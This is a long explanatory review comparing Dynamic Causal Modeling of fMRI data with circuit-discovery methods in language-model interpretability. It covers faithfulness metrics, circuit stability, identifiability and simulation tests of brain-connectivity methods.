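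Handwerker's argument is stronger, because robustness to timing doesn't address a reversal caused by the size of the dip. Comparing blood-flow models is a good idea, but as with comparing wiring diagrams, someone has to think of the right alternative. According to Penny, the 2007 comparison also found that estimates of blood-flow parameters and connection strengths were correlated, so one can compensate for an error in the other. Some blood-flow quantities aren't estimated at all. Hu, Ni and colleagues (2016), in *Influence of Resting Venous Blood Volume Fraction on Dynamic Causal Modeling*, point out that earlier DCM studies had fixed the fraction of a region's volume occupied by venous blood at rest at an arbitrary but plausible value. Like fixing a connection at zero, this is equivalent to using a prior with no width.

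### What takes the place of a prior in circuit research?

Faithfulness depends on choices researchers make before measuring anything. It uses no prior, so the Lindley–Bartlett effect doesn't apply to it. The ablation value and the corrupted sentences define what it means for a component to be absent, and the output measure determines which changes count as damage. Ablating nodes removes more than ablating edges, because a node's output reaches every later component. The threshold for keeping an edge is the closest counterpart to a complexity penalty, since it sets how large an effect must be for the edge to stay in the circuit. These comparisons with DCM are inferences, not taken from published work.

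*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices involved in an ablation experiment and compares seven well-known studies, no two of which used the same combination.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much such choices affect the search for important components. They compared two ways of corrupting a sentence: adding random noise to the numbers that represent a key word, and swapping the word for a similar one, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower".

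Zhang and Nanda first studied how GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recalls facts. Earlier work had used noise and found that the crucial MLPs were in the early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak with swapped words. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. The results also depended on the output measure. With swapped words and the probability of the right answer as the measure, the last token of the subject's name had 4.3 times as much effect as the middle ones. With noise and the logit difference, it had only 0.77 times as much, so a researcher's choice of method and measure could change whether the last token seemed to matter most.

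Zhang and Nanda also searched for the indirect-object circuit, using 500 sentences and counting a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the measure, swapping the second "Tom" for "Anna" identified one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Adding noise identified no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. When they instead corrupted the first two names, almost every method found all three name movers. Every head they found on this task was in Wang and colleagues' circuit, so the methods differed in which parts of it they detected.

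One of the failures occurred because a probability cannot fall below zero. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, lowers the score of the right name. In the corrupted sentences, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring the head could lower this average by at most 0.03. A head needed an effect of −0.027 to count, and head 11.10 went undetected because its effect was −0.022. Using the logit difference, which has no such floor, revealed the head.

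Zhang and Nanda also found a reason to prefer swapped words over noise. On normal sentences, the name movers put 58% of their attention on "Anna". With noise, they put 26% on "Anna" and 21% on "Tom", whereas a swap preserved the original pattern with the names reversed. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered all of the model's preference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had evidently disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove.

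### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and varied only the test. Wang and colleagues' published score was 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score. Ablating heads at every word, instead of only at words where they were inactive in the circuit, lowered it. Replacing activations with values from another sentence generally gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%. The test closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which used edges at specific words, gave a median score well above 100%.

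The score even depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have given them a substantially higher score. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, so a circuit scored as 87% faithful may match the model well on average but badly on many sentences.

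The same paper uses a tiny transformer to show that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation value. The model reports, at each character, what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and the researchers knew exactly how it worked because its weights came from a compiler. One edge carries information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing that edge's value with one from another input of the same length changes nothing, so the edge is left out of the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the information, so the edge is included. Both results are correct because the first experiment tests how the model uses what varies between inputs, while the second tests what it needs in order to work at all.

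### One behaviour, many circuits

Those tests changed the score of a known circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied how much the circuit itself changes when a researcher repeats the search. They used EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In the main experiment, they drew 100 random samples from the original sentences, allowing repeats, and ran the search on each.

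Méloux and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 16 have an overlap of 16/24, or 0.67. The average overlap was also 0.67 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, but it was 0.56 across all the models and tasks, and 0.42 or lower for Llama on a task about comparing years. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

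Part of the variation comes from the model. Even when each edge's effect was measured exactly, its standard deviation across sentences was about half its mean. With EAP's quicker estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many sentences should greatly reduce this noise, but a search still uses a cutoff, and small changes in score can move edges near the cutoff in or out of the circuit.

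Some of the most striking figures come from circuits that barely perform the task, so they are weak evidence about whether good circuits are stable. The Llama circuits for the indirect-object task had an overlap below 0.4, but they also disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of the sentences. In another test on that task, a circuit of three edges and one of 12 had the same error rate. The average overlap was higher, at 0.80, when the team paraphrased the sentences. That doesn't show that rewording matters less than resampling, because the Llama circuits in those runs were much more accurate to begin with.

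The team also varied several settings at once for the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small, producing 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared in a circuit, and only a handful appeared in more than 80% of them. The included edges varied a lot between circuits, but every circuit left out the same 98.6% or so of the model's edges.

### What newer studies add

Some of this instability is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 sentences from a pool of about 10,000 and found that CEAP, a newer method, produced more consistent circuits than EAP-IG and was about equally faithful. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studied image models, the overlap between repeated searches rose steadily as the number of images increased from 8 to 128. Both results suggest that sampling noise and imprecise estimates explain part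 of what Méloux's team found. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0 among three searches that used different random seeds and examples.

An unstable circuit can still do better than a random one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), two searches with different examples found circuits with overlaps of 0.77 for toxic language and 0.58 for sycophancy. The researchers used each circuit to build a steering vector, a direction added to the model's activations to change its behaviour. The vectors from the two searches were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The paper points out that this is partly because each vector averages over many features, which hides differences between individual edges.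 That stability may be enough for someone who wants to reduce sycophancy, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which edges produce it.

Better estimates can't remove differences that come from the sentences themselves. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that different sentence templates activate different circuits and recommends searching for each separately. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested small indirect-object circuits, with 5% of GPT-2's edges, on sentences that listed the two names in different orders:

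| Circuit found on | Faithfulness when "Anna" comes first | Faithfulness when "Tom" comes first |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna and Tom … Tom gave" | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| "Tom and Anna … Tom gave" | −0.25 | 0.12 |

All four scores are poor, but the test sentences affected them more than the search sentences did. The first circuit even scored better on the order that was not used to find it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports the same pattern for Wang and colleagues' circuit, which scored higher when "Tom" came first.

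### Which choices should change the answer?

Some of these choices change the question, so different answers don't contradict each other. Others should make no difference, and when they do, the result contains an error of some kind. The same distinction applies to DCM:

| | Changes the question | Should not change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DCM | How strong a connection the hypothesis allows | Starting point of the search; method of approximating the evidence; differences in blood vessels between regions |
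| Circuits | Ablation value; what the corrupted sentence alters; output measure; kind of sentence | Random seed; which sentences of the same kind happen to be in the sample; whether effects are exact or estimated |

Ablating attention heads with zeros tests what makes the model expect a name at all, as well as how it chooses between names. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages over similar sentences leaves the expectation of a name intact, so it tests only the choice between names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* recommends that researchers decide which of these they want to explain and then pick the ablation to match. Likewise, a claim about edges should be tested by ablating edges, and someone who switches to nodes because the score is higher is no longer testing that claim.

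The threshold is harder to classify. A stricter threshold ought to give a smaller circuit, so a change in size doesn't indicate an error. But if the method works well, the smaller circuit should mostly consist of edges from the larger one. The effect that paraphrasing the prompts should have depends on how broad the claim is. A circuit said to explain how a model identifies indirect objects should still hold when the prompts are reworded, while one said to explain the model's behavior on 15 templates need not.

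The distinction weakens the second charge against circuit research but does not refute it. A score isn't wrong just because it changes with the ablation value, any more than a Bayes factor is wrong because it depends on a prior. But a paper that reports "87% faithful" without explaining how faithfulness was measured makes an incomplete claim. Changes caused by a new random sample are a separate problem, and the evidence against circuit methods there is substantial, at least for EAP-IG.

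DCM researchers can use the formula for the Bayes factor to predict how a wider prior will change the result, but circuit researchers have no comparable formula for predicting how a different ablation will change faithfulness. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and tests the resulting circuits by replacing activations with values from a corrupted sentence. The researchers had to rerun the test with averages instead to learn that the circuits for completing Python documentation then scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but still scored 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B.

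## Can incompatible circuits explain the same behaviour equally well?

Some disagreements between circuits shrink with more data. If two searches return different edges because they used different samples of sentences, larger samples should make their results more similar. Other disagreements would remain however many sentences a researcher tested. Suppose someone knows only that two numbers add up to 10. Measuring the total more precisely will never reveal whether the numbers are 4 and 6 or 3 and 7. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited evidence of the available kind would narrow it to one value. The two numbers are not identifiable from their sum alone, but they are from their sum and difference together.

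The variation between repeated circuit searches could come from either source. To find out which, researchers need cases where they can check every possible explanation.

### Two pathways to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it always equals X. The four candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both, and neither.

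To measure faithfulness here, the researcher sets everything outside the circuit to 0. If the circuit contains only A, the output is "A or 0", which equals X. The same is true if it contains only B, and a circuit containing both leaves the model unchanged. All three circuits are therefore perfectly faithful. Only the empty circuit fails, whenever X is 1. More data can't distinguish between the other three, because there are only two possible inputs and all three circuits give the correct output for both.

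Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. No other preference that treats the two components alike could break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

The researcher can tell the circuits apart by also forcing A or B to take a particular value. Each circuit implies that changing a component inside it may change the output, while changing one outside it should not.

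| Intervention | Network's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only {A, B} is right in every row, and it is the circuit that a preference for small circuits would have rejected.

Setting A to 0 resembles the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to the indirect-object circuit, and that test would also expose {A}.

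This case is easy because it has only two components and we know to intervene on each separately. In a large network, a second pathway may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

### What makes a question answerable?

The same paper generalises from this example. It describes an interpretability task as having three parts: a set of queries about the network, each with a weight; a class of explanations that the researcher is willing to consider; and a measure of error. An explanation's overall error is:

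L(e) = average over queries q of D(network's answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

Here e is the explanation and D measures how far apart the two answers are. In the example, the queries are the rows of the table, the explanations are the four circuits, and the error is how often the predicted output is wrong. If X is 1 with probability 0.5 and all five rows have equal weight, the errors are 0.2 for {A}, 0.2 for {B}, 0.7 for the empty circuit and 0 for {A, B}. If the first row is the only query, {A} and {B} also have an error of 0.

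A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher chose beforehand to ignore. When several explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Adding queries can rule out perfect explanations but can't create new ones, so a researcher can't make a circuit unique by testing it on fewer queries.

Identifiability thus depends on both the network and what researchers can do to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. They argue that ablating a circuit shows that it affects behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the mechanism is located only there.

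Different explanations can account for a behaviour equally well for two reasons, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that many explanations fit the same observations but may disagree about anything nobody observed. It mainly affects predictive methods such as probes, which are classifiers trained to read some property of the text from a model's activations. Two probes might detect positive film reviews equally well while relying on different patterns of activation. Overdetermination means that the network contains several causes of the behaviour, each sufficient on its own, like A and B. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, such as ablation and circuit discovery.

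Researchers can address underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by permitting only simple probes. But to address overdetermination, they need more queries, usually better-targeted interventions.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for circuits that explained a network's behaviour equally well. They trained tiny networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to test every possible circuit.

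The team ran each circuit as a separate network, with everything else removed. For each circuit that computed XOR perfectly, they looked for every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry out its steps. To test a match, they used interchange interventions:

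1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activation of the neurons said to hold some variable of the algorithm.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activation.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm, giving the variable its value from the source.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm produce the same output.

Suppose the algorithm computes XOR as "at least one input is true, and not both are". The base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0). If the algorithm takes the value of "at least one" from the source and "not both" from the base, both are true, so it outputs 1 instead of the 0 it would normally give for the base. If a neuron holds "at least one", copying its activation from the source run into the base run should make the network output 1 as well. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of base and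 source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. Setting A to 1 in the earlier example is also an interchange intervention, because A has that value whenever X is 1.

Interchange interventions are a form of activation patching in which the algorithm is used to predict the result. They are a stricter test than faithfulness, but they did not produce a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms on their first network and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

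The team repeated the experiment on many more networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The circuit counts are minimums, because in these runs the team skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network.

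Some of these explanations differ only in cases that never occur. For one circuit in another XOR network, the paper lists 24 interpretations. In one, a neuron computes "or" from two earlier neurons, and in another it copies the first of them. These descriptions give different results only if the first earlier neuron is false and the second is true. That never happens, because the first stands for "not both inputs are true" and the second for "neither input is true". If we compare only the values that the neurons take on the four possible inputs, the 24 interpretations reduce to six. Real rivals therefore remain, but the largest totals probably exaggerate how many there are.

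The tasks are also very simple, and a function with only four possible inputs can be explained in many ways. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose to four, then levelled off. A network that computes more functions with the same neurons probably has fewer alternative ways to compute each one. Large language models perform many tasks at once, so they might have fewer equally good explanations than these networks, but they also have vastly more components, which could allow more.

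Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could list circuits only in its small final section, where they found 3,209. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

In those experiments, each variable corresponded to a particular set of neurons. Larger networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a list of numbers with separate entries for each variable. They swap the entries for one variable, then reverse the map to convert the list back into activations. The map is usually linear, which amounts to rotating the activations.

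Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any function. They proved that it can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The proof has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
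- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because a layer that keeps all inputs distinct still contains the whole input in some form. A flexible enough map can calculate any variable from that input, whether or not the network does. The map can then produce activations that make the later layers give the required answer.

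The researchers tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Here the giver, Tom, was named second, so the answer is the first name, Anna. Replacing the variable's value with the value from a sentence whose giver was named first changes the algorithm's answer to "Tom".

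A flexible map matched the algorithm to randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. These models had learned nothing, so they could not have been using the algorithm. The experiment thus succeeded even without the proof's fifth condition. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only when the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, and the map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

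The flexible maps had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were not in the maps' training sentences. Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn a map that works on new inputs. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, although a map could pass it and still compute part of the algorithm itself.

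This is closer to underspecification than to overdetermination, even though the method intervenes on the network. An explanation fit the random models because the class of explanations was so large that one was bound to, not because the models contained several real mechanisms. Allowing only linear maps shrinks the class, but researchers would need a reason to believe that the network stores the information linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that view in this case but say they can't justify it formally, and they cite evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly.

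### Do language models have rival circuits?

Researchers can search GPT-2 for circuits that differ as much as possible, though they cannot list every circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a circuit search on the indirect-object task, then repeated it with a penalty for reusing the same edges. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one in 100% of sentences.

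In the small example, removing A does no harm because B can do the whole job. Chen and colleagues' two circuits don't substitute for each other in this way. When either was removed from GPT-2, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, although more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. The shared edges may matter a great deal, or the rest of the model may interfere. Either way, two very different sets of edges can pass the test when run alone, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses two independent mechanisms.

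The test may also be too easy to pass. Across 20 searches, the circuits shared only 11 edges, and those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. The team then cut these to three edges that were still 86.7% accurate. The three edges run from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7 and on to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of names it attends to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head can't attend selectively, so it probably lowers the score of every name in the sentence, and lowers "Tom" more because "Tom" appears twice. That would usually give the right answer, but by a much cruder method than the one Wang and colleagues described.

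Chen and colleagues conclude that even these three edges are not essential. When they treated sentences with "Anna" first and sentences with "Tom" first as separate tasks, they found accurate circuits for each that used none of the three.

A stricter measure of error reduced the disagreement. Chen and colleagues used another search method to compare circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token. Under the stricter measure, the lowest overlap between any two circuits (their Jaccard index) rose from 0.06 to 0.34, and the number of edges common to all of them rose from 35 to 226. Chen and colleagues think the looser measure reveals the diversity of circuits that can do the task, but it is equally reasonable to conclude that the measure is too lenient to distinguish between them.

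Circuits with different edges can still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied 75 circuits that copy repeated sequences, using input words of different frequencies. The edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between inputs with rare and common words also didn't disrupt the computation. These circuits look like different samples of one mechanism. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that were not interchangeable in function. Researchers therefore can't tell from the edges alone whether two circuits are competing explanations.

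An exhaustive test is possible even in a language model if the group of components is small enough. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" often changed the model's preference from the final answer, Scar, to the intermediate one, Simba.

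Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. Where all 12 together changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, which makes sense because a small effect is then enough to change the answer, and many groups of neurons can produce one. Yavuz tested which neurons can change an answer, so the result doesn't establish that the model has two complete circuits for producing it.

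### The same problem in brain models

Two DCM models can also fit the same data equally well. In the invented experiment with V1 and V5, V5 had a self-connection of −0.5 and received an influence of 0.2 from V1, so it settled at 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If both numbers doubled, it would still settle at 0.4. A researcher who measured only the settled level could not tell these models apart, however many scans they collected.

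The half-life of V5's activity is 1.4 seconds in the first model and 0.7 seconds in the second, so the start and end of each stimulus could in principle distinguish them. But the blood response blurs this difference, so the connection strengths may be identifiable in theory but very hard to estimate with a realistic amount of data.

DCM's priors hide some of this difficulty because they settle such ties and leave a definite estimate. A circuit search may settle a tie by something as arbitrary as the order in which it tests the edges. This comparison is an inference from how the methods work. In both fields, a researcher who sees only the final result may not realise there was a tie. Better experiments help in both fields, as when the blank screen separated two explanations of how attention affects V5.

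### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Scientists often choose between equally good explanations by preferring those that are simpler or have other virtues, such as fitting well with what is already known. This is reasonable when the explanations differ only in unnecessary detail. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that having one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Preferring the simpler explanation can also mislead, as the two-pathway example shows. Training doesn't necessarily produce the simplest mechanism, so this preference needs evidence that networks tend to use simple mechanisms.

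Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, even if researchers can't yet prove which one. On this view, when two circuits explain a behaviour equally well, the tests are too limited to tell them apart. This is plausible for the two-pathway network, where the right answer is that both components copy the input. But realists still need evidence that singles out the algorithm, so identifiability matters just as much. They also have to say what counts as implementing an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any alignment map is allowed, a network implements every algorithm for the task it solves.

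Some explanations can be true together because they describe the network at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit can have several valid interpretations if researchers can choose the level of abstraction. For example, "the model finds the name that isn't repeated" and a list of what each attention head does can both be true. Differences in level don't account for the ties that Méloux and colleagues counted, because they fixed the level of description and looked for explanations that disagreed about the algorithm or its location.

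On the pragmatic view, several explanations may be acceptable as long as each helps predict or control the network. Physicists, for instance, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions for every experiment. Two circuits, however, may agree only about the experiments someone has run. In the two-pathway network, {A} is enough to predict every output, but an engineer who removed A to disable the behaviour would find that nothing had changed. Joshi and colleagues accept usefulness as a goal but argue that researchers need to work out when a method that succeeds on one set of prompts should succeed on others.

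## Do brain-connectivity methods recover connections known to exist?

When several explanations fit the data equally well, a method may select the wrong one. Researchers can measure how often this happens only where they already know the connections, and in human brain imaging they almost never do. *From correlation to causation*, which estimates connections from fast fMRI scans, acknowledges that such data generally have no full ground truth, so researchers can judge only whether the results are plausible. Most tests therefore use simulated brains, and a few use animals with electrodes in the regions of interest.

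### Testing methods on simulated scans

*Network modelling methods for FMRI* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known simulations. The team simulated 28 experiments with different networks and flaws in the data, and released the simulated scans on the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim* page. They compared methods ranging from the correlation between two regions to Bayes nets, which estimate one network for all the regions.

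With good data, several methods were good at detecting that two regions were connected, including several Bayes nets and partial correlation, which measures how closely two regions are related after accounting for all the others. Finding the direction of a connection was harder, though the team considered Patel's tau reasonably successful. Methods based on time lags, such as Granger causality, did very poorly.

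The simulator's standard settings, described in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues, 2019), help to explain why. Activity in one region took about 50 milliseconds to affect another. This is near the upper end of real delays, so it should have helped the lag-based methods. But the delay in the blood response varied between regions with a standard deviation of half a second, ten times the delay between regions' activity, and the simulated scanner took only one image every three seconds.

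The most damaging flaw was inaccurate region boundaries. If a boundary includes part of a neighbouring region, the average signal inside it mixes the activity of both, and a method may then attribute one region's connections to the other. Smith, Miller and colleagues advised great caution about results based on regions from a standard anatomical atlas. This supports the critics of DCM who worried about how researchers choose regions, although the simulations tested methods other than DCM.

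A method that detects real connections can also report false ones. Two regions can be correlated without a direct connection. Partial correlation avoids this error but can introduce another. Suppose V1 and a second region both drive V5 but are independent of each other. When V5 is active, a quiet V1 makes it more likely that the second region is active. Controlling for V5 therefore creates a correlation between two unconnected regions. For these reasons, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues left both kinds of correlation out of their own comparison.

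### Was it a fair test?

To produce the data for the 2011 study, the team ran DCM in reverse, choosing the connections first and using its equations to generate the scans. DCM does not appear among the methods in the study's published summary of results, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate DCM is.

Smith, Chen and colleagues (2013), a team led by a different Smith, objected to this design in *Identifying effective connectivity parameters in simulated fMRI*. They argued that simulated data contain only the kind of interaction the researcher put in, so a method designed to find another kind will fail, and its failure is uninformative. This is a reasonable objection to ranking the methods, but it is less reassuring for anyone analysing a real scan, because they don't know which kind of interaction the brain produced.

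Smith, Chen and colleagues ran their own comparison of three methods, using an equation that suited all of them. The methods were stochastic DCM, which allows for random fluctuations in neural activity; an autoregressive model, the kind used in Granger causality; and a switching linear dynamic system, which lets the connections change with the task. All three identified connections better than chance, and the switching system was the most accurate in every type of comparison.

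DCM did better in other simulations. Almgren, Van de Steen and colleagues (2018), in *Variability and reliability of effective connectivity within the core default mode network*, cite two that tested spectral DCM on networks of three and four regions. It estimated the connections between regions accurately, with smaller errors for longer scans, but tended to underestimate each region's self-inhibition. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues also mention good results from a DCM search on simulated networks of six regions. Together with the near-perfect model selection on 200 simulated scans described earlier, these results are solid evidence that DCM can recover connections in small networks when its assumptions hold, but they don't show what happens when a real brain violates those assumptions.

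### Better ways to find direction

Joseph Ramsey, who co-wrote the 2011 study, also worked on methods for inferring the direction of a connection from the shape of the signals instead of their timing. Suppose V1 drives V5, and each region is mostly quiet but has occasional bursts of its own. When V1 has a burst, V5 becomes active too. When V5 is active, the cause may be V1 or a burst that started in V5 while V1 was quiet. The two signals are therefore more closely related when V1 is high than when V5 is high, which suggests that V1 drives V5.

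This reasoning fails if the signals follow a bell curve, because the relationship then looks the same in either direction. According to Sanchez-Romero and colleagues, a filter used in the 2011 study brought the signals closer to a bell curve, which put methods that rely on this reasoning at a disadvantage.

Their 2019 study introduced two methods of this kind, FASK and Two-Step, and tested them against older ones. The 18 simulated networks were small and all contained feedback loops, which had appeared in only two of the 28 earlier experiments. For each analysis, the researchers joined ten simulated scans of ten minutes each. They measured precision, the proportion of reported connections that exist and point the right way, and recall, the proportion of existing connections that the method reports correctly. The new methods averaged over 80% on both. Granger causality found most of the connections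 but wrongly reported many of them as running both ways. No method was good at finding pairs of regions in which one excites the other, which inhibits it in return, because the two effects can cancel out.

These are large improvements, but the researchers were testing their own methods. They also tuned every method on separate simulations in which they knew the right answer. That made the comparison fair, but someone studying a real brain has no such data to tune on.

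The researchers then tried FASK and Two-Step on harder networks, based on the wiring of the macaque brain. Anatomists had mapped this wiring by injecting tracers, which travel along nerve fibres and so reveal the direction of each connection.

| Simulated network | Regions | Directed connections | FASK precision | FASK recall | Two-Step precision | Two-Step recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily pruned | 28 | 52 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
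| Long connections only | 67 | 161 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Full | 91 | 1,615 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.28 |

On the full network, FASK found about 2% of the connections and Two-Step found 28%. Most of the connections they reported were right, so a reader could trust those but could not assume that a connection missing from the results did not exist. The simulated connections were very weak because stronger ones made the activity unstable, and Sanchez-Romero and colleagues point out that real brains may have stronger connections that remain stable. On the network of long connections, quadrupling the number of scans raised FASK's recall from 0.31 to 0.63.

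Patel's tau has done worse since 2011. *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* tested it on one of the original simulations, with 50 regions. The study scored each method by the chance that it ranks a real connection above an absent one, so guessing gives 0.5. Patel's tau scored 0.55, while the paper's new method scored 0.95. The researchers also wanted to include a large-scale version of stochastic DCM, but it took too long to run.

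Simulation results have influenced which methods researchers use. *Effective connectivity among the working memory regions*, for instance, used one algorithm to find connections and another to determine their direction because the pair had been the most accurate in simulations. This is a sensible way to choose, but how well it works depends on how closely the simulations resemble a brain.

The direction of connections may be hard to find partly because the pattern of correlations between brain regions seems to hold little information about it. *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model* (2026) simulated the mouse cortex using its anatomical wiring, then made every connection equal in both directions and refitted the model. The second version reproduced the pattern of correlations just as well as the first. The directed version did better on some other measures, so scans do contain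 some information about direction.

### The epileptic rats

*Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, a 2008 study by David and colleagues, helped start the argument between supporters of DCM and Granger causality. It used rats, in which electrodes could show which brain region was driving the others. The rats were from a strain bred to have absence seizures, which occur about once a minute at rest and last 20 seconds on average. Earlier recordings had traced these seizures to the part of the somatosensory cortex that handles touch on the face.

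The researchers scanned six rats and put electrodes inside the brains of five others. They analysed the somatosensory cortex, the thalamus and the striatum. On average, the electrical spike in the cortex came 5.5 milliseconds before the one in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the one in the striatum. In one of the five rats, the spike in the thalamus came 2.2 milliseconds before the one in the cortex. A second analysis, of how closely the recordings followed one another, also identified the cortex as the driver.

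The scans measured blood volume, using an injected iron compound, instead of the usual BOLD signal. The cortex's blood response was unusually slow. By DCM's estimate, it lasted about 21 seconds, compared with 7 in the thalamus and 8.5 in the striatum. The region that started the seizures therefore seemed to respond late. David and colleagues applied Granger causality before and after removing the blood response:

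| Pair of regions | Electrodes | Granger causality, raw signals | Granger causality, blood response removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum | Cortex drives striatum | Striatum drives cortex | Cortex drives striatum |
| Cortex and thalamus | Cortex drives thalamus | No clear direction | Cortex drives thalamus |
| Striatum and thalamus | No clear direction | Striatum drives thalamus | Striatum drives thalamus |

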